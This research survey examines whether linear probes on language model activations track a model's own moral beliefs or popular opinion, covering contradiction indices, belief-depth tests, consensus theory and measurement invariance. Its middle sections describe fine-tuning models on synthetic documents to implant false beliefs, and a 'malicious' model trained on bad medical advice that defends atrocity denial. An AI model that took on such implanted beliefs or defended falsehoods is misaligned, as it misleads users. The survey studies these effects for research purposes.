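Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. After fitting a probe to all four versions, they checked whether it treated the two statements as opposites. One of their measures is the contradiction index:

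CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives 0.92 to the "Yes" version of the safe statement and 0.08 to the "No" version, and gives 0.14 and 0.86 to the same versions of the harmful statement, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If it gives 0.85 and 0.15 for the safe statement and 0.88 and 0.12 for the harmful one, it accepts both, and the index rises to 0.77. A model that accepted every harmful statement and rejected every safe one would also get a low index, because it would be perfectly consistent.

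Their other new measure, polar consistency, compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one. Its ideal value is near zero, but a probe that returned 0.5 for every statement would also score exactly zero. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore advise using both measures together with the probe's accuracy at separating harmful from safe statements. This accuracy reached at least 75% at 28% of the layers in the larger of their 16 models, but at only 1.6% of the layers in the smaller ones.

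A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, whereas the difference between negated pairs and reworded pairs was only 0.07. So the probes were responding to the meaning of "not", not just to the presence of an extra word. But "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is harmful, false and widely rejected, and removing "not" reverses all three, so the control can't show which of them the probe detects.

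The labels in this study mark harmfulness, and the statements mix descriptions ("Indigenous cultures are not advanced") with prescriptions ("Men should not show vulnerability"). People disagree about which side of the claim "It is wrong to eat meat" is harmful, so a researcher can't calculate the probe's accuracy on it. They could still calculate the contradiction index for that claim and its negation, "It is not wrong to eat meat". A low value would show that the probe treats the two as opposites, but not which property it distinguishes them by.

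Two studies from 2026 instead looked for the categories of moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each foundation in 14 models. They took the average activation for scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for scenarios about the others, or about breaches of social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In the seven models without instruction training, every direction separated the posts better than chance, though the researchers report only that the AUROCs were above 0.55.

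Steering along these directions also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the relevant score rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength. However, the directions measure which moral category a statement falls under, not whether the model accepts it. "It is wrong to eat meat" and "It is fine to eat meat" both concern harm to animals, so both might score high on the care direction.

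*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared moral sentences with closely matched neutral ones for six foundations (the five above plus liberty). In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the directions for these foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Six non-moral directions, for properties such as tense and sentiment, averaged 0.013, so the moral directions share something that the others lack. This may be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacked the control needed to rule this out.

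The same study trained probes only to tell neutral sentences from dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks hospital rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". That goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not label the dilemmas by the model's verdict, so the probes could not show whether it had reached one. Of the researchers discussed here, only Lu and colleagues built their direction from the model's own verdicts on moral claims.

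### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A probe can also find a moral property that doesn't affect the model's judgment. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, describes an example in the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

The researchers took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract accounts of each. They asked the models whether the actions were justified and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They also fitted a linear probe to tell sympathetic accounts from condemning ones.

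| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift toward "Yes" after the sympathetic account | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Highest cosine similarity between the framing direction and the "Yes" minus "No" direction | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The shifts are in logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000, while a shift of 0.04 raises them by about 4%. The probe does almost as well on the pretrained model, even though the framing had no detectable effect on that model's verdict. High accuracy on the pretrained model would not satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

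The researchers copied the instruction-tuned model's activations from one account into its processing of another, and confirmed that the information affects the verdict. At layer 20, copying in one direction recovered 89% of the difference between the verdicts, and copying in the other recovered 52%. Nine other instruction-tuned models also gave more favorable verdicts after sympathetic accounts.

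Another possible explanation for the pretrained result is that a model that has only learned to continue text doesn't use "Yes" or "No" to give a verdict on the story. A fairer test would have the model complete a sentence such as "What he did was" and check whether the framing made "right" more likely than "wrong". Until someone runs that test, the result shows only that the framing doesn't affect the yes-or-no answer, and it may still affect others.

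*Decoded but Unused* also gives evidence on whether the valence-assent axis is about belief. In the instruction-tuned model, the framing direction was somewhat similar to the difference between "True" and "False" (0.16) and between "good" and "bad" (0.09), but less similar to the difference between unrelated words such as "cat" and "dog" (0.04). A sympathetic description might therefore raise a truth probe's score without changing which claims the model accepts. A researcher could check for this by comparing the probe's scores for the meat claim after a warm description and after a hostile description of the same farmer.

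### How deep a belief goes

Tests of belief depth measure how a model uses a claim over a longer conversation or task. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) counts a belief as deep if the model applies it in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny and represents it internally much like its other knowledge.

They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the correct temperature is 350°F). They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models usually relied on the false claim in the tasks and defended it when challenged. Models that got the claim only from a prompt also relied on it, but often abandoned it when challenged.

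The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Either test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about how settled the belief was.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted these tests for their role-play study. They inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, then either challenged the claim ("Many experts disagree") or asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on it, to see whether the model would reason from the claim. Another model judged the replies.

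The malicious model in this study was trained on bad medical advice. Its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale from false (0) to true (1). It reasoned from its false claims 82% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the models trained to talk like historical figures.

It is tempting to conclude that the model had acquired evil moral beliefs, but most of the statements behind the 0.28 are at least partly factual. It is the average of a rise of 0.29 for denials of atrocities and a rise of 0.27 for praise of the people responsible. The instructions for generating the statements defined "TRUE" as "the factually correct / morally aligned / good stance", so the same label covered facts and values. The appendix gives examples and separate results for 13 categories, including these:

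| Category | Example of a statement labeled "false" | Kind of claim | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical denial | Auschwitz was only a labor camp | Factual | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.16 |
| Praise of atrocity figures | Stalin was a great leader who saved the Soviet Union | Mixed | +0.27 | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| Conspiracy theories | The moon landing was staged | Factual | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
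| Betrayal | You should break inconvenient promises to friends | Evaluative | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Crime | Shoplifting is a smart way to get what you want | Mixed | +0.07 | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Moral controls | Torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable | Evaluative | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Violence | Genocide is sometimes justified | Mostly evaluative | +0.03 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
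| Simple facts | Paris is the capital of Germany | Factual | +0.01 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

Scores for the plainest moral falsehoods hardly changed on Llama. They changed more on Qwen 2.5 14B, but scores for simple factual falsehoods also rose by 0.08 on that model, so part of the change wasn't specific to morality. Even the results for statements praising people responsible for atrocities are hard to interpret, because the "true" counterpart of calling Stalin a great leader is a statement about how many people his regime killed. None of the examples is a contested moral question like whether it is wrong to eat meat.

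The behavioral results also need careful interpretation, because the malicious models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple facts, and defense rates were not reliably highest in the categories where probe scores rose most. A general tendency to defend any statement may explain some of this, but it can't explain all of it, because the Llama version defended malicious falsehoods 56% of the time and true statements only 35% of the time.

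The models trained as historical characters provide better evidence that scores and behavior are connected. Each model was more likely to defend a false belief from its character's era if that belief had a higher probe score. The correlation was weak (r = 0.21) but positive for 14 of the 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues found no such correlation across individual statements in the malicious model (r = −0.05).

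### A belief-depth test for a moral premise

Someone could run a similar test on the meat claim by training one copy of a model on documents that take for granted that eating meat is wrong, and another on documents that take for granted that it is permissible. The two sets of documents should make the same factual claims about animal consciousness, health and the climate, because differences there could also lead the copies to give different advice. A third copy, with no extra training, could play a committed vegetarian in response to a prompt.

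A moral belief affects a model's advice only if the model also has a suitable aim, so the question should supply one. For example, suppose a caterer promises to serve nothing that is wrong to eat, then serves beef. If asked whether the caterer broke the promise, a model that accepts that eating beef is wrong should say yes. Asking for a menu would be a worse test, because a model might suggest vegetables for reasons of cost, health or caution.

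**Defending the premise.** "Many experts disagree" is a poor challenge to a moral claim because it is unclear who the experts are, and it might reasonably make a thoughtful person less confident. A better test would compare a challenge that gives no reason ("Are you sure?") with one that gives a relevant fact, such as that the meat was grown from cells without harming an animal. A model that holds the belief because of harm to animals should keep it when asked "Are you sure?" but make an exception for the cultured meat.

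A contested moral question has no accepted answer to use as a control for the model's tendency to defend whatever it has said, but the opposite claim can serve as one. The researcher writes "It is wrong to eat meat" as the model's own statement in half of the conversations and "It is permissible to eat meat" in the other half. Suppose the copy trained to condemn eating meat defends the first claim 60% of the time. If it also defends the second 55% of the time, it is mostly defending whatever it has said. If it defends the second only 10% of the time, it is committed to the premise that eating meat is wrong.

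Sturgeon and colleagues' rubric for the reasoning test counts an answer as inconsistent with the claim if it "aligns with mainstream / aligned views". For a contested moral claim, this would make the measurement depend partly on public opinion. The researcher should instead write down in advance which answers follow from the premise. Hedged answers also need their own category, because a model that is 60% confident in the premise ought to hedge.

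**Reading the probe.** The researcher should score the premise, its negation and several rewordings in each copy, and measure how much the scores differ between copies. This training may change the truth direction. In the malicious Llama model, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to the old one. The original probe showed rises of 0.48 for denial and 0.56 for praise, while a newly fitted probe showed rises of 0.29 and 0.27. The researcher should therefore report results from both probes. Training on about a hundred moral premises instead of one would also help the researcher see whether the model defends and reasons from the premises whose scores changed most.

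If the probe scores, the defense of the premise and the reasoning from it all change together, and the copy that is only role-playing a vegetarian doesn't show the same pattern, there is real support for interpreting the scores as a measure of belief. If a trained copy defends the premise and reasons from it but its score doesn't change, the probe may be missing the state that the model uses for moral claims.

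## Separating the model's stance from its estimate of public opinion

Documents that take for granted that eating meat is wrong can teach a model both that eating meat is wrong and that many people think so. If the truth probe's score rises after the model is trained on them, either lesson could be the cause. Ordinary training raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a language model learns about morality mainly from what people have written.

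### What a model learns from moral text

A model that predicts text benefits from representing what people tend to condemn. After "He stole his grandmother's savings, which was", the next word is more likely to be "despicable" than "delightful", and a model can predict this without itself condemning theft. This is a good reason to expect language models to represent popular moral opinion even before a company trains them to act as assistants.

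Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What is Right*, found early evidence of this in BERT, a language model much smaller than today's. They put verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I steal?" and used principal component analysis to find the main axis of variation in BERT's representations of the questions. They then scored phrases along this axis and compared the scores with people's yes-or-no answers. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best, so the stronger results depended partly on which verbs the researchers chose.

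Their phrases included "eating meat":

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

A human score of 0.0 means that half the group said yes to "Should I eat meat?", and 0.8 means that 90% did. BERT's score for eating meat is level with its score for stealing and far from both groups' scores. An association between meat and harm could explain this, since "harming animals" scored −1.0, so the result does not establish that BERT had its own objection to meat. Agreement on clear-cut phrases such as "killing people" can produce a high overall correlation even if the scores for contested phrases are badly wrong. Schramowski and colleagues say that the scores reflect the norms of the unknown group of people who produced the training data,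 and they warn against using them as moral advice.

Reblitz-Richardson also attributes the relationships among the moral directions described earlier to the training text. Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The models' directions showed no sign of this grouping, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. But with only six foundations, even a perfect match to the predicted grouping could not have reached statistical significance, so the result is weak evidence that the training text affects how the directions relate more than human moral psychology does.

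### What high agreement can show

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four models label moral claims without human labels to learn from. These were base models, trained only to continue text. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a few randomly labeled claims and keeps revising the labels. It favors labels that the model can easily predict from the other labels and that don't contradict each other. On 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", each model's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time.

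Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities. But we would expect the same result from models that had learned to predict people's moral opinions. The Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, and its creators released it as a record of the participants' views, not as a standard of right and wrong. Popular opinions also predict one another. If people condemn stealing from a shop, they probably condemn stealing from a neighbor, so a search for mutually predictable labels could easily find popular opinion. The prompt's wording also supports this explanation, because it ended with "I think this Claim is", and a base model completes such a sentence by predicting what its writer would say.

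The same method did well on parts of ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on the commonsense morality questions, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 52% to 60% on the utilitarian comparisons.

So that the questions would have clear answers, Hendrycks and colleagues threw out scenarios on which annotators disagreed and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This suited their aim of measuring how well models predict widespread moral judgments, but it means that 96% accuracy shows only that a model's labels match opinions shared by nearly everyone in the annotators' countries (the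 United States, Canada and Britain). A model could reach that accuracy whether it had firm views on capital punishment or no moral views at all.

For the utilitarian comparisons, annotators ranked scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would find them, so the labels are estimates of popular taste. Freire, Tan and Gleave (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, found that the main axis of variation in some models' representations predicts these rankings about as well as a version of BERT trained on the benchmark. They suggest that such an axis can serve as a utility function, a measure of how good an outcome is, but it could equally measure what the model expects Americans to enjoy.

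A model's reasons may reveal more than its verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons that human annotators and models gave for 500 scenarios from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time. When annotators or models called an action wrong, they also chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and respect. The overlap between two sets of choices, calculated as the number of principles they share divided by the number that appear in either set, averaged 0.69 between these three models but only 0.35 between models and people.

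This doesn't settle whether the verdicts were the models' own, because a model may not give the majority's reasons whether it is predicting the majority's verdict or has a view of its own. The overlap among the human annotators' choices was also only 0.42, not much higher than the overlap between the models' choices and theirs.

### Inferring a group's answers without a key

To test the consensus reading, a researcher needs to know what a group accepts. A simple majority vote gives careless and careful respondents equal weight. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a more refined method for anthropologists, who often don't know the answers to the questions they ask, such as how people in Guatemala classify diseases. The method, cultural consensus theory, uses the pattern of agreement between respondents to estimate both the group's shared answers and how well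 each respondent knows them.

The theory assumes that each question has one correct answer for the whole group, that people answer independently of one another, and that a given person is equally likely to know the answer to each question. That probability is the person's competence, d. Someone who doesn't know the answer picks one at random.

Suppose two people with competences d₁ and d₂ answer a series of yes-or-no questions. The probability that both know the answer to a given question is d₁d₂, and then they are certain to match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess at a yes-or-no question has a one-in-two chance of matching whatever the other person says. The rate at which they match, M, is therefore

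M = d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁d₂)/2

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

2M − 1 = d₁d₂

If both competences are 0.6, their product is 0.36 and M = 0.68.

We can calculate only the product of two people's competences from their answers, but adding a third person lets us calculate each competence separately. Suppose Ann and Ben give the same answer to 68% of questions, and each of them matches Cara on 74%. The product is then 0.36 for Ann and Ben and 0.48 for each pair that includes Cara. The only competences that fit are 0.6 each for Ann and Ben and 0.8 for Cara.

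The researcher can now weigh their answers. Allowing for lucky guesses, Ann and Ben are each right 80% of the time and Cara 90%. Suppose yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If Ann and Ben say yes to a question and Cara says no, the odds that the group's answer is yes are (0.8/0.2) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9), or 16 to 9, which is a probability of 64%. Estimating competence this way requires many questions. With only 100, the match rate of 68% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, and *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* cautions against assuming that differences in estimated competence are real.

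"Correct" here means correct according to the group. If the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat, a vegetarian in a community of meat eaters would seem less competent for disagreeing, even if she knew exactly what her neighbors thought. A researcher can therefore use the method to learn what a community believes, but not whether the community is right.

It also fails when respondents belong to several cultures with different answers. If two people each have a competence of 0.8, and their groups give the same answers to half the questions and opposite answers to the rest, they would match on 82% of the first half and 18% of the second, or 50% overall. The formula would put the product of their competences at zero, as if at least one of them had guessed throughout. If their groups disagreed on every question, the product would be negative, which the model doesn't allow.

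To check whether respondents share one set of answers, researchers look at whether a single factor explains most of the agreement between them. If a second factor explains nearly as much, they probably don't. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, developed a version of the theory that can detect several cultures in the same data. This check would be useful for American views on abortion, where a bare majority could hide two groups with opposite answers.

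Language models may also misjudge what a group thinks. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, had ten models answer questions from the World Values Survey as people in ten countries would, and applied cultural consensus theory to both the models' answers and the real ones. On perceptions of corruption, the models' consensus matched the human one for at least 80% of the questions. On ethical values, it matched for only 34% in the five more ethnically diverse countries and 50% in the other five. The two answers had to be the same after rounding, so close answers could count as failures, and several of the models were small or old. Still, the consensus reading concerns the model's estimate of what people think, and a survey of real people may be a poor guide to that estimate.

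### A test on claims that divide them

A researcher can separate the belief reading from the consensus reading by using moral claims on which the model disagrees with most people. The researcher first has to establish the model's stance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the stance it consistently expresses as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. They used factual questions and discarded any that the assistant got wrong, a step that a study of contested moral claims has to leave out.

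A model could still give five matching answers because it follows the wording of the question. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of how consistent models' values are, compares the positions a model takes across paired questions about a controversial issue. It counts two responses as agreeing if they take the same position, even if their reasons differ, which is the right standard for identifying a stance. A researcher could ask about each claim twice, with wording that favors the claim and then the opposite view, and keep the claims on which the model's position doesn't change.

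The next step is to measure the model's estimate of what other people accept. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms like this one. If the rate is similar for moral claims, a researcher would need about 2,000 of them to find 200 on which the model's own answer differs from its estimate of the majority view.

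The simplest approach would be to keep only claims for which the model's estimate of the majority view matches a survey of the chosen group, G. The researcher can then fit a second probe to predict whether most people in G accept a claim, using the activation at the end of the bare claim as the input and the survey result as the label. The researcher should choose claims so that the model accepts half of those that most of G accepts and half of those that most of G rejects. Otherwise, the second probe might learn the model's stance. The final comparison should exclude the claims used to fit this probe.

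Lu's experiment on correct and incorrect answers suggests two further precautions. Lu read the activations before asking for the model's judgment, so the probes could not simply pick up its reply. Lu also kept only clear judgments, those where the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30%.

The table shows what the truth probe might return for 400 new moral claims, 100 in each group. All the numbers are invented.

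| | Most of G accepts the claim | Most of G rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model accepts the claim** | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| **The model rejects the claim** | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model's acceptance raises the average score by 0.45 whatever the majority thinks, and the majority's acceptance raises it by 0.20 whatever the model thinks. The averages therefore fit the formula

truth score = 0.20 + 0.45 × stance + 0.20 × majority

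where each variable is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Stance accounts for about 84% of the variation between the four averages and majority opinion for about 16%. This would favor the belief reading, while also showing that the probe responds to popularity to some extent. If the two effects were the other way round, the consensus reading would be the better explanation.

Suppose the researcher had instead used 1,000 claims in unequal groups, with 450 that the model and the majority both accepted, 450 that both rejected, and 50 in each of the two mixed groups. The average score would be 0.61 higher for claims the model accepts than for those it rejects, and 0.56 higher for claims the majority accepts than for those it rejects. Stance and popularity would seem almost equally good at predicting the score, although the effect of stance is more than twice as large.

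For a finer comparison, the researcher can replace the majority's yes or no with the second probe's score, then remove each of the two variables in turn and check how much worse the formula predicts the truth score for new claims. A weak second probe could make the truth probe seem to follow the model's stance more closely than it does. If the second probe classified only 75% of claims correctly, with errors equally common in all four groups, the apparent effect of majority opinion would shrink from 0.20 to 0.10.

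The claim about eating meat can separate the two readings only if the model's stable stance is that eating meat is wrong. Few American adults call it morally wrong, so if the model's stable stance is that it is permissible, both readings predict a low score. A score of 0.82 would then fit neither reading and would most likely be an artifact.

### Does the probe add anything to the model's answer?

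A truth probe is useful only if it provides information that the model's answer doesn't. If the probe always matches the model's stated stance, the researcher could get the same information by asking the model.

On factual questions, a probe can separate the model's stance from its estimate of public opinion. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction from 50 questions with known answers and used it to choose between the options in multiple-choice tests. On science and general knowledge questions, this method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the advantage was between 38 and 52 points. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap might be smaller in more capable models.

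This advantage is hard to reproduce on contested moral questions because they have no agreed answer key, and the researchers used one both to find the direction and to show that its choices were better. The directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were also nearly unrelated to one another in two of the three models where the researchers compared them, with cosine similarities below 0.15. A direction that improves factual answers may therefore have little to do with moral answers.

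For a moral claim, the probe can still prove useful by predicting what the model will do. A researcher could try to predict whether the model will say that the caterer in the earlier example broke the promise by serving beef, first from the model's stated view on eating beef and then from that view together with the probe's score. If the stated view alone predicted 80% of the replies and adding the score brought this to 81%, the probe would hardly be worth the effort. An increase to 90% would suggest that the activation contains something relevant that the stated view leaves out. (These percentages are invented too.)

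A probe could also help when the model isn't speaking as itself. Von Klinski and colleagues told models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and inserted both true and false answers after the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted on plain factual statements ranked the true answers above the false ones with an AUROC of only 0.607. The researchers' own probe, trained partly on questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly, reached 0.976. It still separated answers that agreed with the model's default belief from those that contradicted it, even though the character would have given the false ones.

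They also identified what some of the older probes had been tracking. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe fitted on plain statements scored 0.070, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. In another test, the model played a character who privately held a false belief, and the same probe scored 0.621. The character test is a small-scale version of the consensus problem, since a probe meant to track the model's default belief could instead track the belief of someone mentioned in the prompt. Even passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks the model's default belief. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes was almost perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for rival explanations, yet scored only 0.171 when the model played characters with false beliefs.

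To try something similar with morality, a researcher could have the model play a character who rejects the model's default moral views. If the truth probe still gives high scores to claims the model accepts by default, it is detecting something that doesn't appear in the character's answers. The test should use claims that the model accepts by default but most people don't. Otherwise, a probe that tracked public opinion would give the same result.

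### If consensus decides what is right

A relativist could object that there is no distinction for the test to detect. If an action is wrong only because one's society disapproves of it, then an estimate of that disapproval is an estimate of whether the action is wrong.

This doesn't follow, even if the relativist is right about morality. Water is H₂O, but a child can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O. Similarly, a model that doesn't accept the relativist's theory could believe both that eating meat is wrong and that its society approves of it. The relativist would have to say that the model is mistaken about meat, but the model would still have the belief, and a belief probe should detect it.

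People often hold views they know are unpopular. In Nguyen and colleagues' survey, 89% of respondents agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and all respondents, including the 11% who disagreed, expected most other people to agree. The 11% distinguished their own view from what they expected others to think. People who dissent on moral questions can make the same distinction, regardless of what makes moral claims true.

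If the model accepts relativism, its moral beliefs would depend on its estimate of public opinion, but the two could still be different numbers. Suppose the model believes that a practice is wrong if a majority of its society disapproves of it. If it is 95% sure that a majority disapproves, and its best estimate of the share who disapprove is 55%, a perfect belief probe should return 0.95, whereas a probe that tracked the share would return 0.55. Claims on which there is a narrow but reliable majority would therefore be especially useful for testing such a model.

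The choice of group also matters. A relativist model that took its standards from philosophers would often disagree with American public opinion, and this would look like an independent stance in a test that used only American surveys. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with other groups whose standards the model might be following.

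## Whether scores on facts and on morals share a scale

A probe could track the model's own stance on moral claims but score them on a different scale from factual claims. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both track temperature, but a reading of 30 is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit. If the scale changes when a probe is moved from claims about cities to claims about ethics, a score of 0.82 for "It is wrong to eat meat" doesn't show that the model accepts the claim as firmly as a factual claim with the same score, and it may not show that the model accepts the claim at all.

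### What invariance requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition, which Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score, ξ is the attribute, y is some level of it, g is a group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that among people with the same level of the attribute, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their score. If equally extraverted men and women tend to score differently on a test of extraversion, the test isn't invariant.

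For a truth probe, statements take the place of people, and facts and morals are the two groups. If the model accepts a moral claim and a factual claim to the same degree, the two should have the same expected score and the same spread around it. This condition makes Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity more exact. The two domains can still have different average scores, since a model may well accept a smaller share of the moral claims than of the factual ones.

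One score per statement isn't enough to test this. Psychologists ask each person several questions, and the equivalent here is to score each statement with several probes or in several wordings. They usually use the reflective model described earlier, with an intercept added:

score = intercept + loading × attribute + error

The intercept is the expected score when the attribute is zero, and the loading is how much it rises when the attribute rises by one. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of invariance. Its example is three questions about immigration that researchers ask in Germany and the United States.

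| Level | What must match between the groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the attitude is related to age in each country |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Which country has the more negative attitude on average |

None of these tests requires knowing which answers are correct. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* describes the same sequence of tests for a scale of supernatural beliefs, which are at least as disputed as moral ones.

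### A verdict that reverses

Let zero stand for a claim on which the model is undecided, with positive values for acceptance and negative values for rejection. Suppose that factual claims have an intercept of 0 and a loading of 2, and that a claim scores 0.6. (The scores in this example are raw totals, from before the sigmoid.) Ignoring error,

0.6 = 0 + 2 × attribute, so the attribute is +0.3,

and the model leans toward accepting the claim. Now suppose that moral claims have an intercept of 0.8 and a loading of 1. For a moral claim with the same score,

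0.6 = 0.8 + 1 × attribute, so the attribute is −0.2,

and the model leans toward rejecting it. Someone who read the moral score on the factual scale would get the verdict backwards.

Confusing the two scales matters more at some scores than at others. The 0.82 for the meat claim came from a total of 1.5, which corresponds to +0.75 on the factual scale and +0.7 on the moral one. These values are close because, with these invented numbers, the two scales happen to cross at a total of 1.6.

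Such differences could easily arise. Moral sentences may be more emphatic than sentences about cities, which could raise the moral intercept. The moral loading will be lower if the model represents its acceptance of moral claims along a direction that only partly overlaps the probe's. The valence-assent axis likewise only partly overlapped the axis for facts.

With metric invariance alone, the researcher could compare differences between scores across the two domains but couldn't tell whether the model accepts a given moral claim. For example, if the loading were 2 in both domains, a gap of 1 between two scores would mean a difference of 0.5 in acceptance, whether the claims were moral or factual. Even without metric invariance, the researcher could still rank moral claims by acceptance, provided they all share one intercept and one positive loading.

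### Anchor items

Scalar invariance is hard to establish because a higher average score has two possible causes. Suppose moral claims score 0.8 higher than factual ones on average, and the loading is 2 in both domains. The scores would be the same whether the moral intercept was 0.8 higher or the model accepted the moral claims more firmly, by 0.4 on average.

To choose between them, psychologists use anchor items, questions they have reason to think work the same way in both groups. A probe builder would need claims for which the model's level of acceptance is known from another source.

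Uncontroversial moral claims are the obvious candidates. Suppose "It is wrong to torture children for fun" scores 1.8 and "It is fine to torture children for fun" scores −0.2. If the researcher assumes that the model accepts the first at +1 and the second at −1, the intercept is the midpoint of the two scores, 0.8, and the loading is half the gap between them, 1.

Such claims are easy to find. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, describe a collection called MoralChoice, which contains 687 scenarios where annotators agreed on the preferred action about 90% of the time and 680 where they reached no consensus. But uncontroversial claims have three weaknesses as anchors:

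- **Strength.** The model may not accept them as firmly as the researcher assumes. If the true levels were +0.5 and −0.5, the loading would be 2 instead of 1. The intercept would still be 0.8, though, so the researcher would still know which scores mean acceptance and which mean rejection.
- **Popularity.** As with uniformity, a probe that tracked public opinion would pass too, so the researcher should add claims that the model stably accepts and most people reject.
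- **Tone.** Sentences about torture are more disturbing than sentences about meat. If that affects the score, an intercept from the first kind won't apply to the second, and milder anchors, such as "It is wrong to push in front of people in a queue", would be safer.

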